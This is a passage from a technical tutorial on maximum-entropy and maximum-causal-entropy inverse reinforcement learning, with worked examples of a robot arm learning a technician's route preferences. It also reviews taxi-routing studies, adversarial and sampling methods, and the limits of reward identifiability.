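Suppose routes A and B begin with the same close step, from the shelf to a point in the aisle. From there, A reaches the bench in one more close step, and B reaches it in two clear steps. Route C goes round in five clear steps. With the fitted weights, each clear step multiplies a path's weight, exp(θ·f), by 1/12, and each close step multiplies it by 1/864.

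The backward pass computes, for each state *s*, a number Z(s), the total weight of all the ways to finish from there. It starts with Z = 1 at the bench and uses the rule

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′)

where r(s, a) is the reward of the step and s′ is the state it leads to. This gives

Z(aisle) = 1/864 + (1/12)² = 7/864

Z(shelf) = (1/864)(7/864) + (1/12)⁵ = 10/746,496

An action's probability is its share of the sum for that state. At the shelf, the step into the aisle contributes 7 parts out of 10, so its probability is 70 per cent. In the aisle, the probability is 1/7 for the close step to the bench and 6/7 for the clear way round.

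The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the shelf and divides it according to these shares. Of the carries, 70 per cent reach the aisle, where 10 per cent continue along A and 60 per cent turn off along B. The other 30 per cent follow C. The expected number of close steps is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected length is 0.7 + 0.1 + (0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 5) = 3.5. Both match the demonstrations, so the gradient is zero and the fit is complete. If they did not match, the program would use the difference to adjust θ and run both passes again.

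The work grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the longest path, rather than with the number of paths. The numbers themselves become tiny, however. Z(shelf) is already about 0.00001 in this example, and a 400-step path at −2.5 per step has a weight that an ordinary computer number rounds to zero. Snoswell and colleagues recommend storing logarithms and adding with the identity

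ln Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + ln Σ exp(xᵢ − c), where c is the largest xᵢ

### The trap at the terminal states

The first line of Ziebart and colleagues' published algorithm sets Z to 1 for every state, although their text describes working back from the terminal states, where the task ends. Following that line literally causes errors, because starting with Z at 1 in an unfinished state counts paths that merely stop there as complete.

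In the example with three routes, four rounds of the backward rule do not follow route C all the way to the bench. With a starting value of 1 everywhere, the pass counts the first four steps of C as a finished path and omits the penalty for the fifth. Route C then gets 84 per cent of the probability at the shelf instead of 30 per cent. A fifth round removes the error here, but in most workspaces an arm can wait or turn back, so some paths remain unfinished after any number of rounds.

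The correct starting values are 1 at the terminal states and 0 everywhere else. Lecture slides by Luz (2019), also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) both describe this starting point. There must be at least as many rounds as steps in the longest path that matters, and the terminal states must keep their value of 1 throughout.

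Snoswell and colleagues handle demonstrations of different lengths by adding a state that gives zero reward on entry and that no path can leave. They pad shorter demonstrations with this state to match the length of the longest one. The padding changes none of the probabilities, and computing time grows in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration instead of its square.

The same paper reports that a 2010 revision changed how the algorithm treats terminal states. It also proves that the 2008 and 2010 versions both compute wrong expected counts for some tasks with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart confirmed to the paper's authors that the published algorithms are approximate. Many online implementations follow the published versions.

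Such errors can make predictions much less accurate. Snoswell and colleagues fitted reward weights to 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, using a road network where each turn always led to the same road, and predicted the routes of 5,808 other trips. The median share of route distance predicted correctly was 64.3 per cent with their exact algorithm and 31.4 per cent with the 2008 algorithm. Choosing the shortest route scored 50.5 per cent, and random weights scored 27.1 per cent. Anyone who reuses old code should first test it on a network small enough to list every path by hand.

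The sum Z can grow without limit even with correct starting values. For example, an arm might have two ways to wait in place, each with a reward of −0.51, which multiplies a path's weight by 0.6. Each extra wait then multiplies the combined weight of the possible paths by 1.2, so Z is infinite even though every reward is negative. The Google Maps study had convergence failures and sudden jumps in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and managed them with careful starting weights, step sizes and stopping rules. In the same study, starting the backward pass with the weight of the best path from each state made training 16 per cent faster without reducing accuracy.

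Exact sums are infeasible for very large or continuous tasks. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the partition function as the main computational difficulty in such tasks and estimates it from sampled trajectories.

### Choosing whole paths or single actions

Other probabilistic methods apply the exponential rule to each action instead of each path. In these models, the person chooses an action with probability

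P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

where Q*(s, a) is the reward of taking action *a* and then following the best path from there. A person who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths between two points. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch, while path 3 is separate from the start. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the first choice is between two equally good directions, so path 3 gets 50 per cent, and paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. On the return trip the probabilities differ, although the paths and their rewards are the same. This effect, known as label bias, occurs because the action-level model divides probability only among the branches at each junction, so paths that pass through many junctions get less.

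Label bias can make a worse path the most likely one. If path 3 had a reward 0.1 lower than the others, the action-level model would still give it a probability of 47.5 per cent, against 26 per cent for each of the better paths. Label bias can also distort the inferred reward. If a person used the three paths equally often, fitting the action-level model to their choices would give path 3 a reward ln 2, or about 0.69, lower than the others.

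The opposite error is also possible. A person who really does decide at each junction would produce the 50–25–25 split without preferring any path, and a maximum-entropy fit would wrongly assign path 3 a reward 0.69 higher than the others. Which model suits a task depends on how people make their choices, which is an empirical question. For the three carrying routes, with the weights fitted above, the two models give similar probabilities. The action-level model gives 9.5, 57 and 33 per cent, and the maximum-entropy model gives 10, 60 and 30.

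### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model how drivers choose routes. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the GPS positions to a network of over 300,000 road segments and split the recordings into about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the rest for training and tested the models on the other 7,403.

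The 22 features counted the miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. All the drivers shared one set of weights. To save time and limit loops, the researchers compared each recorded trip with a restricted set of reasonably good paths instead of every possible one. The models then predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination. In the table, a trip counts as closely matched if at least 90 per cent of its distance agrees with the prediction.

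| Model | Distance matched | Trips closely matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level weights, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on both measures. It also gave the recorded trips a higher average log-probability than the action-level model did (−6.85 against −7.91). But it led the action-level model by only about one percentage point on the distance measure, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning weights rather than from the choice of model.

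A much larger dataset has since supported maximum entropy's advantage over maximum margin, but not over action-level models. The Google Maps study compared the methods in nine cities. With linear rewards for driving, maximum entropy and an action-level model each predicted the exact route on 45.2 per cent of trips, compared with 42.4 per cent for a maximum-margin method and 42.7 per cent for travel times with hand-set penalties. The action-level model gave recorded trips a higher probability than maximum entropy did in five of the eight comparisons, which covered two kinds of vehicle and four kinds of reward.

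The most accurate method in that study was a hybrid that considered all paths for the next ten steps and assumed the best path after that. It trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that drivers may think similarly, weighing nearby options and approximating the rest of the route.

A distribution over paths can also help to predict where someone is going. Suppose a person has travelled from point *x* to point *y*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible goal *g* is

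P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × Z(y→g) / Z(x→g)

where P(g) is how likely the goal was beforehand and Z(y→g) is the total weight of all paths from *y* to *g*. Goals that the movement has brought closer become more likely. Ziebart and colleagues proposed this for drivers, and a robot could apply the same calculation to a technician walking towards one of several benches.

Good predictions are only indirect evidence of what the drivers wanted. Nobody knew their true preferences, so the study could not compare the learned weights with them. The fastest route alone matched 72 per cent of the distance they drove, so their routes give limited evidence of other motives. The weights describe 25 drivers as a group and may not fit any one of them. The features also left out traffic and passengers' instructions, so an apparent preference for wide roads could partly reflect either.

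Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matched feature counts covers performance but not the reward weights. Snoswell and colleagues ran simulations with a known reward and found that the learned rewards led to better policies as the number of demonstrations grew. However, they measured error by comparing the values of the resulting policies, not the rewards.

An example from Nottingham in the Google Maps study shows how a weight can improve predictions without reflecting a preference. The map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model, which had a separate reward for every road segment, learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. The model then predicted the correct route, but someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham prefer roads with gates.

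## Extending the method to uncertain outcomes and continuous motion

The fit in the previous section assumes that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. That holds well enough on a road network, but not in an aisle where a colleague may step back at any moment. The fit also has to visit every state, which no computer can do for the detailed motion of an arm with seven joints. Much of the later work on the method addresses one of these limits.

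### Why the 2008 formula overrates gambles

Suppose a colleague is standing in the aisle while the technician carries the tray. The technician can wait two time steps for the colleague to leave, with a reward of −1 per step, or squeeze past at once. Squeezing past gives a reward of 0 if the colleague stays still and −4 if the colleague steps back and they collide. Each outcome happens half the time, so both choices have an expected reward of −2.

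The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues handled chance by multiplying each path's weight, exp(θ·f), by the probabilities of the transitions along it. The weight of an action is then the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes:

waiting: exp(−2) = 0.135

squeezing past: ½ exp(0) + ½ exp(−4) = 0.509

Squeezing past has 79 per cent of the total, so the 2008 formula gives it a probability of 79 per cent. A model that uses the expected reward gives 50 per cent. The results differ because the exponential of a bad outcome's reward is close to zero and hardly affects the average. If the reward for a collision were −100, the 2008 formula would still give 79 per cent, while the expected-reward model would give a probability close to zero.

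Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error with a similar gamble. The formula behaves as if the actor could secure a lucky outcome by giving up a small amount of reward, equal to the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. For an even chance, this is ln 2, or 0.69. In the aisle example, the formula predicts that 98 per cent of attempts to squeeze past end well, although the true figure is 50 per cent. No policy could produce this distribution, because the actor does not control what the colleague does.

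This error might be acceptable in a forecast, but not in a machine that acts on the model. An arm that tried to squeeze past on 79 per cent of its carries would collide on about 40 per cent of all carries, whereas the formula predicts collisions on 1.4 per cent.

The error also distorts the fitted weights. Suppose the technician squeezes past on only one carry in ten. The lucky outcome alone gives squeezing past a weight of ½, so the formula can match the behaviour only if waiting has a *positive* reward of at least 0.75 per step, however large the penalty for a collision. A robot with that reward would wait for its own sake. If the formula uses expected rewards and the reward for waiting stays at −1 per step, the same behaviour implies a much more believable collision penalty of about 8.4.

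### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis develops the remedy, which is to maximise a different entropy. Causal entropy is the randomness of the actions alone, each conditioned only on what the actor knew at the time. For a task of T steps, it is

H(π) = E[−Σ γᵗ ln πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

The entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Even if the model used the true odds of a collision, it would add a bonus of ln 2 to squeezing past because the colleague is unpredictable, and would predict that the technician chooses it two times in three. Maximising causal entropy adds no such bonus. When outcomes are certain, the two entropies are equal.

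Following Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the problem is to find the policy π that

maximises H(π)

subject to E_π[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = E_D[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where E_π is the average under the policy and E_D the average over the demonstrations. The action probabilities in each state must also add up to one. With one multiplier per feature, the Lagrangian is

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(E_π[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_D[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)])

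The multipliers again turn out to be the reward weights. For any fixed θ, the demonstrated average is a constant, so the best policy is the one with the highest sum of expected reward and causal entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero gives the soft Bellman equations:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a]

Vₜ(s) = ln Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a|s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

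with V equal to zero after the last step. Q is the long-run value of an action and V the value of a state. Ordinary planning uses the same equations with a maximum over actions in place of ln Σ exp, hence "soft". In the aisle, Q is −2 for both actions and V is −2 + ln 2, so each action has a probability of one half.

These equations closely resemble the backward pass in the previous section. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, V(s) is the logarithm of Z(s), the total weight of all the ways to finish from *s*. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 rule averages Z over the possible next states, while the soft Bellman equations average ln Z. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the 2008 rule can overvalue an action with uncertain outcomes but never undervalue it.

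When outcomes are certain, the policy avoids the label bias of the earlier action-level models, even though it chooses one action at a time. In the example of the three equally good paths, two share their first stretch. That stretch has an extra value of ln 2 because it can continue in two ways, so it gets two thirds of the probability and each path gets one third.

The training loop is the same as in the previous section, except for two changes. The backward pass uses the soft Bellman equations, and the forward pass divides probability according to both the policy and the transition probabilities. The difference between demonstrated and expected feature counts still determines each change to θ.

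Matching feature counts is again equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, but Gleave and Toyer point out that this holds only if the demonstrated transitions occur in their true proportions, so it fails in small samples. If the technician squeezes past twice in ten carries and the colleague happens to step back both times, the demonstrated collision count is twice what the technician's choices would produce on average. Feature matching then overestimates the technician's tolerance of collisions. Directly maximising the probability of the recorded actions avoids this error because it does not use the outcomes as evidence about preferences.

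### Fitting around a demonstrated path

The causal version still needs a table of transition probabilities and a value for every state. With only 20 positions per joint, a seven-joint arm has 1.28 billion configurations, before counting speeds. Gammelli and colleagues describe most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as a loop of two coupled steps. In the exact method, the step that finds a policy takes nearly all the computing time, and most methods for large tasks try to reduce the computation it needs.

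Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid planning during the fit altogether. They compare each demonstrated path only with small variations of itself. Write u for the list of all *d* action values along the path, g for the slope of the total reward at u, and C for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If a quadratic approximates the reward near u, the sum over alternative paths becomes a Gaussian integral with a known value, and

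ln P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀC⁻¹g + ½ ln|−C| − (d/2) ln 2π

At a peak the curvature is negative, so the first term penalises any slope and the second rewards sharpness. Fitting therefore favours weights that put each demonstration near the top of a sharp peak.

For example, suppose the only choice is the distance u at which to pass a person, and the reward is −½k(u − c)², where c is the preferred distance and k is the strength of the preference. Three demonstrations pass at 38, 40 and 45 centimetres. In the best fit, c is their average, 41, and k is one divided by their variance, or 0.115. More consistent demonstrations would give a larger k.

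When Levine and Koltun added links to a simulated arm, the rewards their method learned lost little quality, whereas a grid-based version of MaxEnt IRL became intractable beyond two links. Their method can also learn from demonstrations that are good only locally, such as those of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. In a simulated navigation task with such examples, it found the right behaviour, but grid-based MaxEnt IRL did not, however many examples it had.

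However, the fit ignores the choice between routes. A technician who takes the wide path when the direct one is open reveals a lot about how much closeness matters, but this method compares the wide path only with slightly wider or narrower ones. It also needs features with useful slopes. The earlier feature that equals 1 within 30 centimetres of the technician has zero slope on either side of the boundary, so an engineer would have to replace it with a smooth function of distance. Levine and Koltun's version also assumes that outcomes are certain and the number of steps is fixed.

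When the robot uses the reward in a new room, a local planner needs a rough path to start from, and a bad one can lead it round the wrong side of an obstacle. Byravan, Montfort and colleagues addressed this problem in *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration* by combining two models. They scattered 210,000 configurations of a seven-joint arm between the start and the goal, linked each to its 15 nearest neighbours, and used MaxEnt IRL on this graph to choose a rough route. A local model then smoothed the route.

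Four people gave 16 demonstrations each for three tasks. On scenes withheld from training, the system succeeded 90 per cent of the time at approaching an object from the right and 88 per cent from the left. It succeeded only 66 per cent of the time at carrying a can of liquid without tilting it, perhaps because the graph was too sparse to represent small changes of angle. Without the smoothing, its success rate with the can was 45 per cent. The system also has to build a new graph for every scene, and the number of points it needs grows exponentially with the number of joints.

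### Estimating the sums from sampled paths

Another approach is to try out a limited number of paths and estimate the expected feature counts from them. Sampling from the model itself would require the policy that is so expensive to compute. Importance sampling draws paths from some easier distribution *q* instead and gives each path the weight

w(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / q(τ)

The estimate of the expected counts is Σ w(τ)f(τ) / Σ w(τ), where both sums run over the sampled paths.

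In the example with routes A, B and C, the fitted model gives them probabilities in the ratio 1 to 6 to 3. Suppose a program picks routes at random ten times and gets A four times, B three times and C three times. Its estimate of the number of close steps is

(4×1×2 + 3×6×1 + 3×3×0) / (4×1 + 3×6 + 3×3) = 26/31 = 0.84

The exact value is 0.8. But if the ten picks were five of A and five of C, the estimate would be 0.5, because reweighting cannot make up for a route missing from the sample. This is a serious problem for an arm, since hardly any random joint motions carry a tray to a bench.

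Relative-entropy methods draw their samples from a fixed baseline policy. The robot or a simulator produces the paths, so the true transition probabilities appear in both the model and the sampling distribution *q* and cancel out, and the learner doesn't need to know them. However, these methods still multiply transition probabilities by exp(reward), so the model again treats lucky outcomes as more likely than they are. Path-integral methods use the same kind of exponential weights, often on noisy variations of a known path, and work well only if there are good alternatives near that path.

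Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improved the sampling distribution *q* during the fit. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, a few steps of reinforcement learning follow each change to the reward, moving *q* towards high-reward paths while keeping it varied. The policy need not be optimal, because the importance weights correct for the difference. In practice, the method also had to mix in paths that resembled the demonstrations, and it used a reward network and penalties designed for reaching tasks. Its mathematics holds only when outcomes are deterministic.

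Newer methods such as *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still rely on sampling, but the specific 2016 method is now mainly a historical starting point.

### Neural-network rewards

All of these methods can use a linear reward, but a weighted sum cannot express a preference such as "keep the cup upright, but only near electronics" unless someone supplies that combination as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network g(φ(s), θ) that turns the features of a state into its reward. Here θ stands for all the parameters of the network. The gradient has two factors:

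(demonstrated visits − expected visits) × (change in the reward per change in θ)

The first factor is a number for each state. If 70 per cent of the demonstrations pass through the aisle and the current model predicts 50 per cent, the aisle's number is +0.2. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then adjusts the parameters to raise the aisle's reward. The rewards of other states with similar features will usually rise too. With a single linear layer, the procedure reduces to ordinary MaxEnt IRL.

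In simulations where 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random, the network did about as well as the best earlier methods on a standard benchmark and better on one where the features interacted in complicated ways. Layers that process neighbouring squares of a map together can also learn spatial features from raw input. Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm plans by averaging V over next states, as the soft Bellman equations require, so it avoids the 2008 formula's bias towards risky actions.

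The network does not reduce the computation needed for planning, because the algorithm still solves a known MDP after every update. The likelihood is no longer concave, so different starting parameters can lead to different rewards. Gleave and Toyer add that the original maximum-entropy justification, which rests on matching feature counts, does not apply to a nonlinear reward, although the fit still maximises a likelihood and tends to work well. An engineer also no longer has a short list of weights. Neural rewards have nevertheless become standard for camera images, where nobody can write down suitable features by hand.

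### Adversarial training

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that controls the robot. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given state and action came from the person or the robot. It has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

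where f is the function to learn and π(a|s) is the robot's current probability of the action. The policy then trains on the reward

ln D − ln(1 − D) = f(s, a) − ln π(a|s)

Suppose the person and the robot reach some state equally often, but the person takes a certain action there 60 per cent of the time and the robot takes it 30 per cent of the time. The best discriminator has D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, and the robot's reward for the action is ln 2. The reward falls as the robot takes the action more often, and reaches zero when the robot matches the person's 60 per cent.

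This removes the need for a transition table, a partition function and importance weights. It also evaluates single actions, which Gleave and Toyer report works much better than evaluating whole paths. If training succeeds, f equals Q − V, the advantage of an action over the state's soft value, which is not yet the reward. AIRL includes an extra term meant to separate the reward from the advantage, and the next section covers when such a reward carries over to new situations.

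The theory describes the end point of training but does not guarantee that training reaches it. The main results also assume that outcomes are certain. Tasks that end early cause a more practical problem. Many implementations give zero reward after the task ends, and some networks can output only positive or only negative rewards before then. With positive rewards the robot learns to keep going, and with negative ones it learns to finish quickly. Either behavior can look like skill even if the network has learned nothing about the task, so Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

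AIRL worked on simulated bodies and some Atari games, but physical robots were harder because adversarial methods could need thousands of attempts. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to do a pick-and-place task from scratch in under 40 minutes. Their system, MPAIL2, learns from recorded observations of the task, without the actions. Like AIRL, it trains the reward and the robot's behavior against each other, but it adds a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions in a compressed form. A path-integral planner uses these predictions to compare possible motions before the robot moves. MPAIL2 also reuses all its past experience, whereas AIRL learns only from its latest attempts.

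The table gives success rates on two real robot arms, averaged over three training runs per task. "Best" is the best version saved during training and "last" is the final one.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Without the planner, best | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

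The planner matters, particularly early in training, when the reward changes quickly and the policy network cannot adapt fast enough. A version of AIRL did so badly in simulation that Han and colleagues did not try it on the robots. A reinforcement learning baseline scored zero on every real task despite having rewards and recorded actions, but that comparison covers only a short period of training. The gap between the best and last versions from training is a bigger concern, because the researchers picked the best one afterwards by measuring success, and there is still no reliable rule for when to stop. People also had to reset the objects, and a restricted workspace kept the robot safe while it practised.

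MPAIL2's reward also means something different from a maximum-entropy reward. MPAIL2 assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and learns the reward that maximises the difference in average reward between the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, subject to a smoothness penalty. This is closer to Abbeel and Ng's margin than to the maximum-entropy model, which describes how often people choose second-best paths. MPAIL2 may produce a skilled robot without giving a usable estimate of how a technician trades time against closeness.

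Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, took the opposite course, keeping the maximum-entropy model and dropping the contest. Their program first practises reaching many automatically chosen states, with no demonstrations or rewards. Given a single demonstration τ, it then infers which goal state *g* the person was heading for:

P(g|τ) ∝ P(g) exp(r_g(τ)) / Z_g

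where r_g(τ) is the reward that the path earns if *g* is the goal. Z_g is large for goals that are easy to reach, so dividing by it prevents the program from favouring them. Suppose a path earns a reward of 2 for either a bench or a shelf in a corner, but ln Z is 1.5 for the bench and 0.5 for the shelf. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, the shelf has a probability of 73 per cent. Leaving out Z would make it 50 per cent, and Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier family of methods identifies the wrong behaviour for this reason.

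Their program outperformed earlier single-demonstration methods on standard control benchmarks, and it needs no further training after receiving the demonstration. But a goal state can't easily represent how someone wants the robot to get there, such as keeping away from people. Their path formula also multiplies transition probabilities by exp(reward), so when outcomes are uncertain, Gleave and Toyer's warning about gambles applies to it.

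### Choosing a method

| Task | What is available | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a million states | Transition probabilities, good features, few demonstrations | Maximum causal entropy with a linear reward |
| Up to about a million states | Transition probabilities, many demonstrations, no good features | Maximum causal entropy with a neural-network reward |
| Smooth arm motion with predictable results | Smooth features, few demonstrations | Local approximation, with a graph if there are several routes |
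| Too many states to list, predictable results | A simulator and some demonstrations that succeed | Importance sampling with an adaptive sampling distribution |
| Camera images, unknown dynamics | Time for the robot to practise, and a closed-off space | Adversarial training with a world model |

The limit of a million states is only a rough guide, based on the mobile-robot task of Shiarlis and colleagues.

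For an arm working beside a technician, it is usually worth trying to reduce the task to a small number of states before turning to a method for large tasks. The most important preferences often concern a few decisions, such as which side to pass on, whether to wait and when to hand over a part. An engineer can describe these with a few thousand states, estimate from recordings how often the technician steps back, and fit readable weights exactly. An ordinary motion planner can then work out the joint movements. Adversarial training makes more sense for skills such as grasping, which the robot can practise when nobody is nearby.

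## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

Each fitting method returns a single reward, although many others would explain the same demonstrations equally well. More data removes only part of this ambiguity. To see what remains, suppose the behavioural model describes the person exactly, which it never quite does, and the person gives unlimited demonstrations. The learner then has the probability of every action in every state, as well as the transition probabilities.

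### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Under maximum causal entropy, the probability of an action is exp(Q − V), where Q is the long-run value of the action and V is the value of the state. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

R(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

The data supply the first term, but V cannot be observed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any choice of V gives a reward consistent with the person's policy. If V assigns an arbitrary number to each state and R is computed from the formula, then Q(s, a) equals ln π(a|s) + V(s), and ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to one. The soft Bellman equations therefore hold, and the resulting policy is the person's.

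A task with 100 states and five actions has 500 rewards to find. Each state supplies only four independent action probabilities, since the fifth follows from the others. The data therefore fix 400 numbers and leave 100 free, one for each state.

Replacing one choice of V with another changes the reward by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

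The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in the aisle and zero everywhere else. Stepping into the aisle then adds 9 to the reward. Stepping out on the next move subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Neither number affects the choice of path, although anyone who read this reward would think that the technician likes entering the aisle and dislikes leaving it.

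If the reward also depends on what happens after the action, it can change in a second way without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose a technician hands parts to a colleague, who catches 90 per cent of fast handovers and drops the rest. A reward of +1 for a catch and −9 for a drop averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as a reward of zero for both outcomes. The technician has to choose an action before knowing the outcome, so only the average matters, and both rewards predict the same behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the term S′-redistribution for a change that moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the expected reward.

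Skalse and Abate prove that these two changes account for all the ambiguity. Two rewards produce the same causal-entropy policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution or both, and the same is true of Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Neither change alters the ranking of policies in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, so the ambiguity does not harm a robot that works in the same cell with the same discount factor. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, but it changes how consistent the predicted behaviour is, so the data determine the scale as long as the model fixes how random the person is.

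A demonstrator who always acts optimally, like the technician who always takes the wide path, shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Except in special cases, such demonstrations do not determine how the remaining policies rank, so occasional second-best choices are useful evidence. They also rule out the all-zero reward, which predicts completely random actions under the causal-entropy model.

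### How a small change can reverse the best choice

Now suppose the colleague puts on stiff gloves and catches only half of the fast handovers. The table gives the average reward for a fast handover under each of four reward functions that fit the original demonstrations.

| Reward for a catch and a drop | 90% caught | 89% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −9 | 0 | −0.1 | −4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
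| +100 and −900 | 0 | −10 | −400 |
| −100 and +900 | 0 | +10 | +400 |

Suppose also that a slow handover always succeeds but is worth −1 overall because it takes longer. Without gloves, the fast handover is better under every reward. With gloves, the slow handover is better under the first reward, because it is worth −1 and the fast one is worth −4. A robot that had learned the second reward would still choose the fast handover and drop half the parts.

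The fourth reward function gives the robot a positive reward for dropping parts, yet it fits the demonstrations perfectly. The demonstrations do not limit how large these values can be, so even a fall from 90 to 89 per cent can matter. Under the third reward function, this fall gives the fast handover a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for the slow one.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the rewards that fit any given behaviour include pairs whose distance under the new probabilities is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. If one reward in such a pair is the true one and the learner returns the other, the learner's error is at or near the maximum.

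They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land on each of three squares: the one directly to the right and the two diagonals on that side. One reward might give +1 for any of these squares, and another might give −1 for the square directly to the right and +2 for each diagonal. The move averages +1 under both rewards. Once the floor is dry, the robot always lands directly to the right, which gives +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

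Changing the discount factor has a similar effect if the person's actions affect what happens next. If the robot plans with γ = 0.91 instead of 0.90, the bonus for entering the aisle no longer cancels the penalty for leaving it. The difference is 0.1 with a potential of 10, but 100 with a potential of 10,000.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems show that badly wrong rewards fit the data, but not that a learning algorithm will choose one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers worst cases. If the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for a simple one, the learned reward may well be close to the true one, as long as the simple rewards that fit the data also agree in the new environment.

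A penalty on large weights is one way to favour simple rewards. It would helpfully rule out the two rewards in the hundreds, but it would also select (0, 0) over (+1, −9), which is wrong if the technician minds drops. Better evidence has to come from more varied demonstrations or knowledge about the task.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward but act under different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula for R must give the same answer in both environments, although each has its own unknown values V. With 100 states and five actions, this gives 500 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not change behavior in the endless, discounted tasks that the theorem covers. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on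 the state and action, so the result of a handover, such as a part lying on the floor, has to be represented as a state.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. For each action *a*, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the transition matrices of the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

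An engineer can run this test before anyone gives a demonstration. However, small errors in the estimated transition tables can change the rank, so the test may pass only because of those errors. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values, which show how strongly the equations respond in each direction. If the largest is many times the second smallest, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the reward.

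Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the person demonstrates in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks in which part of the state changes regardless of the person's actions, such as a conveyor belt that runs on a fixed timetable. A bonus for every moment the belt is running adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so the technician's behaviour cannot reveal whether they value it. This ambiguity matters once the robot is connected to the belt's controls, because its actions can then change how long the belt runs.

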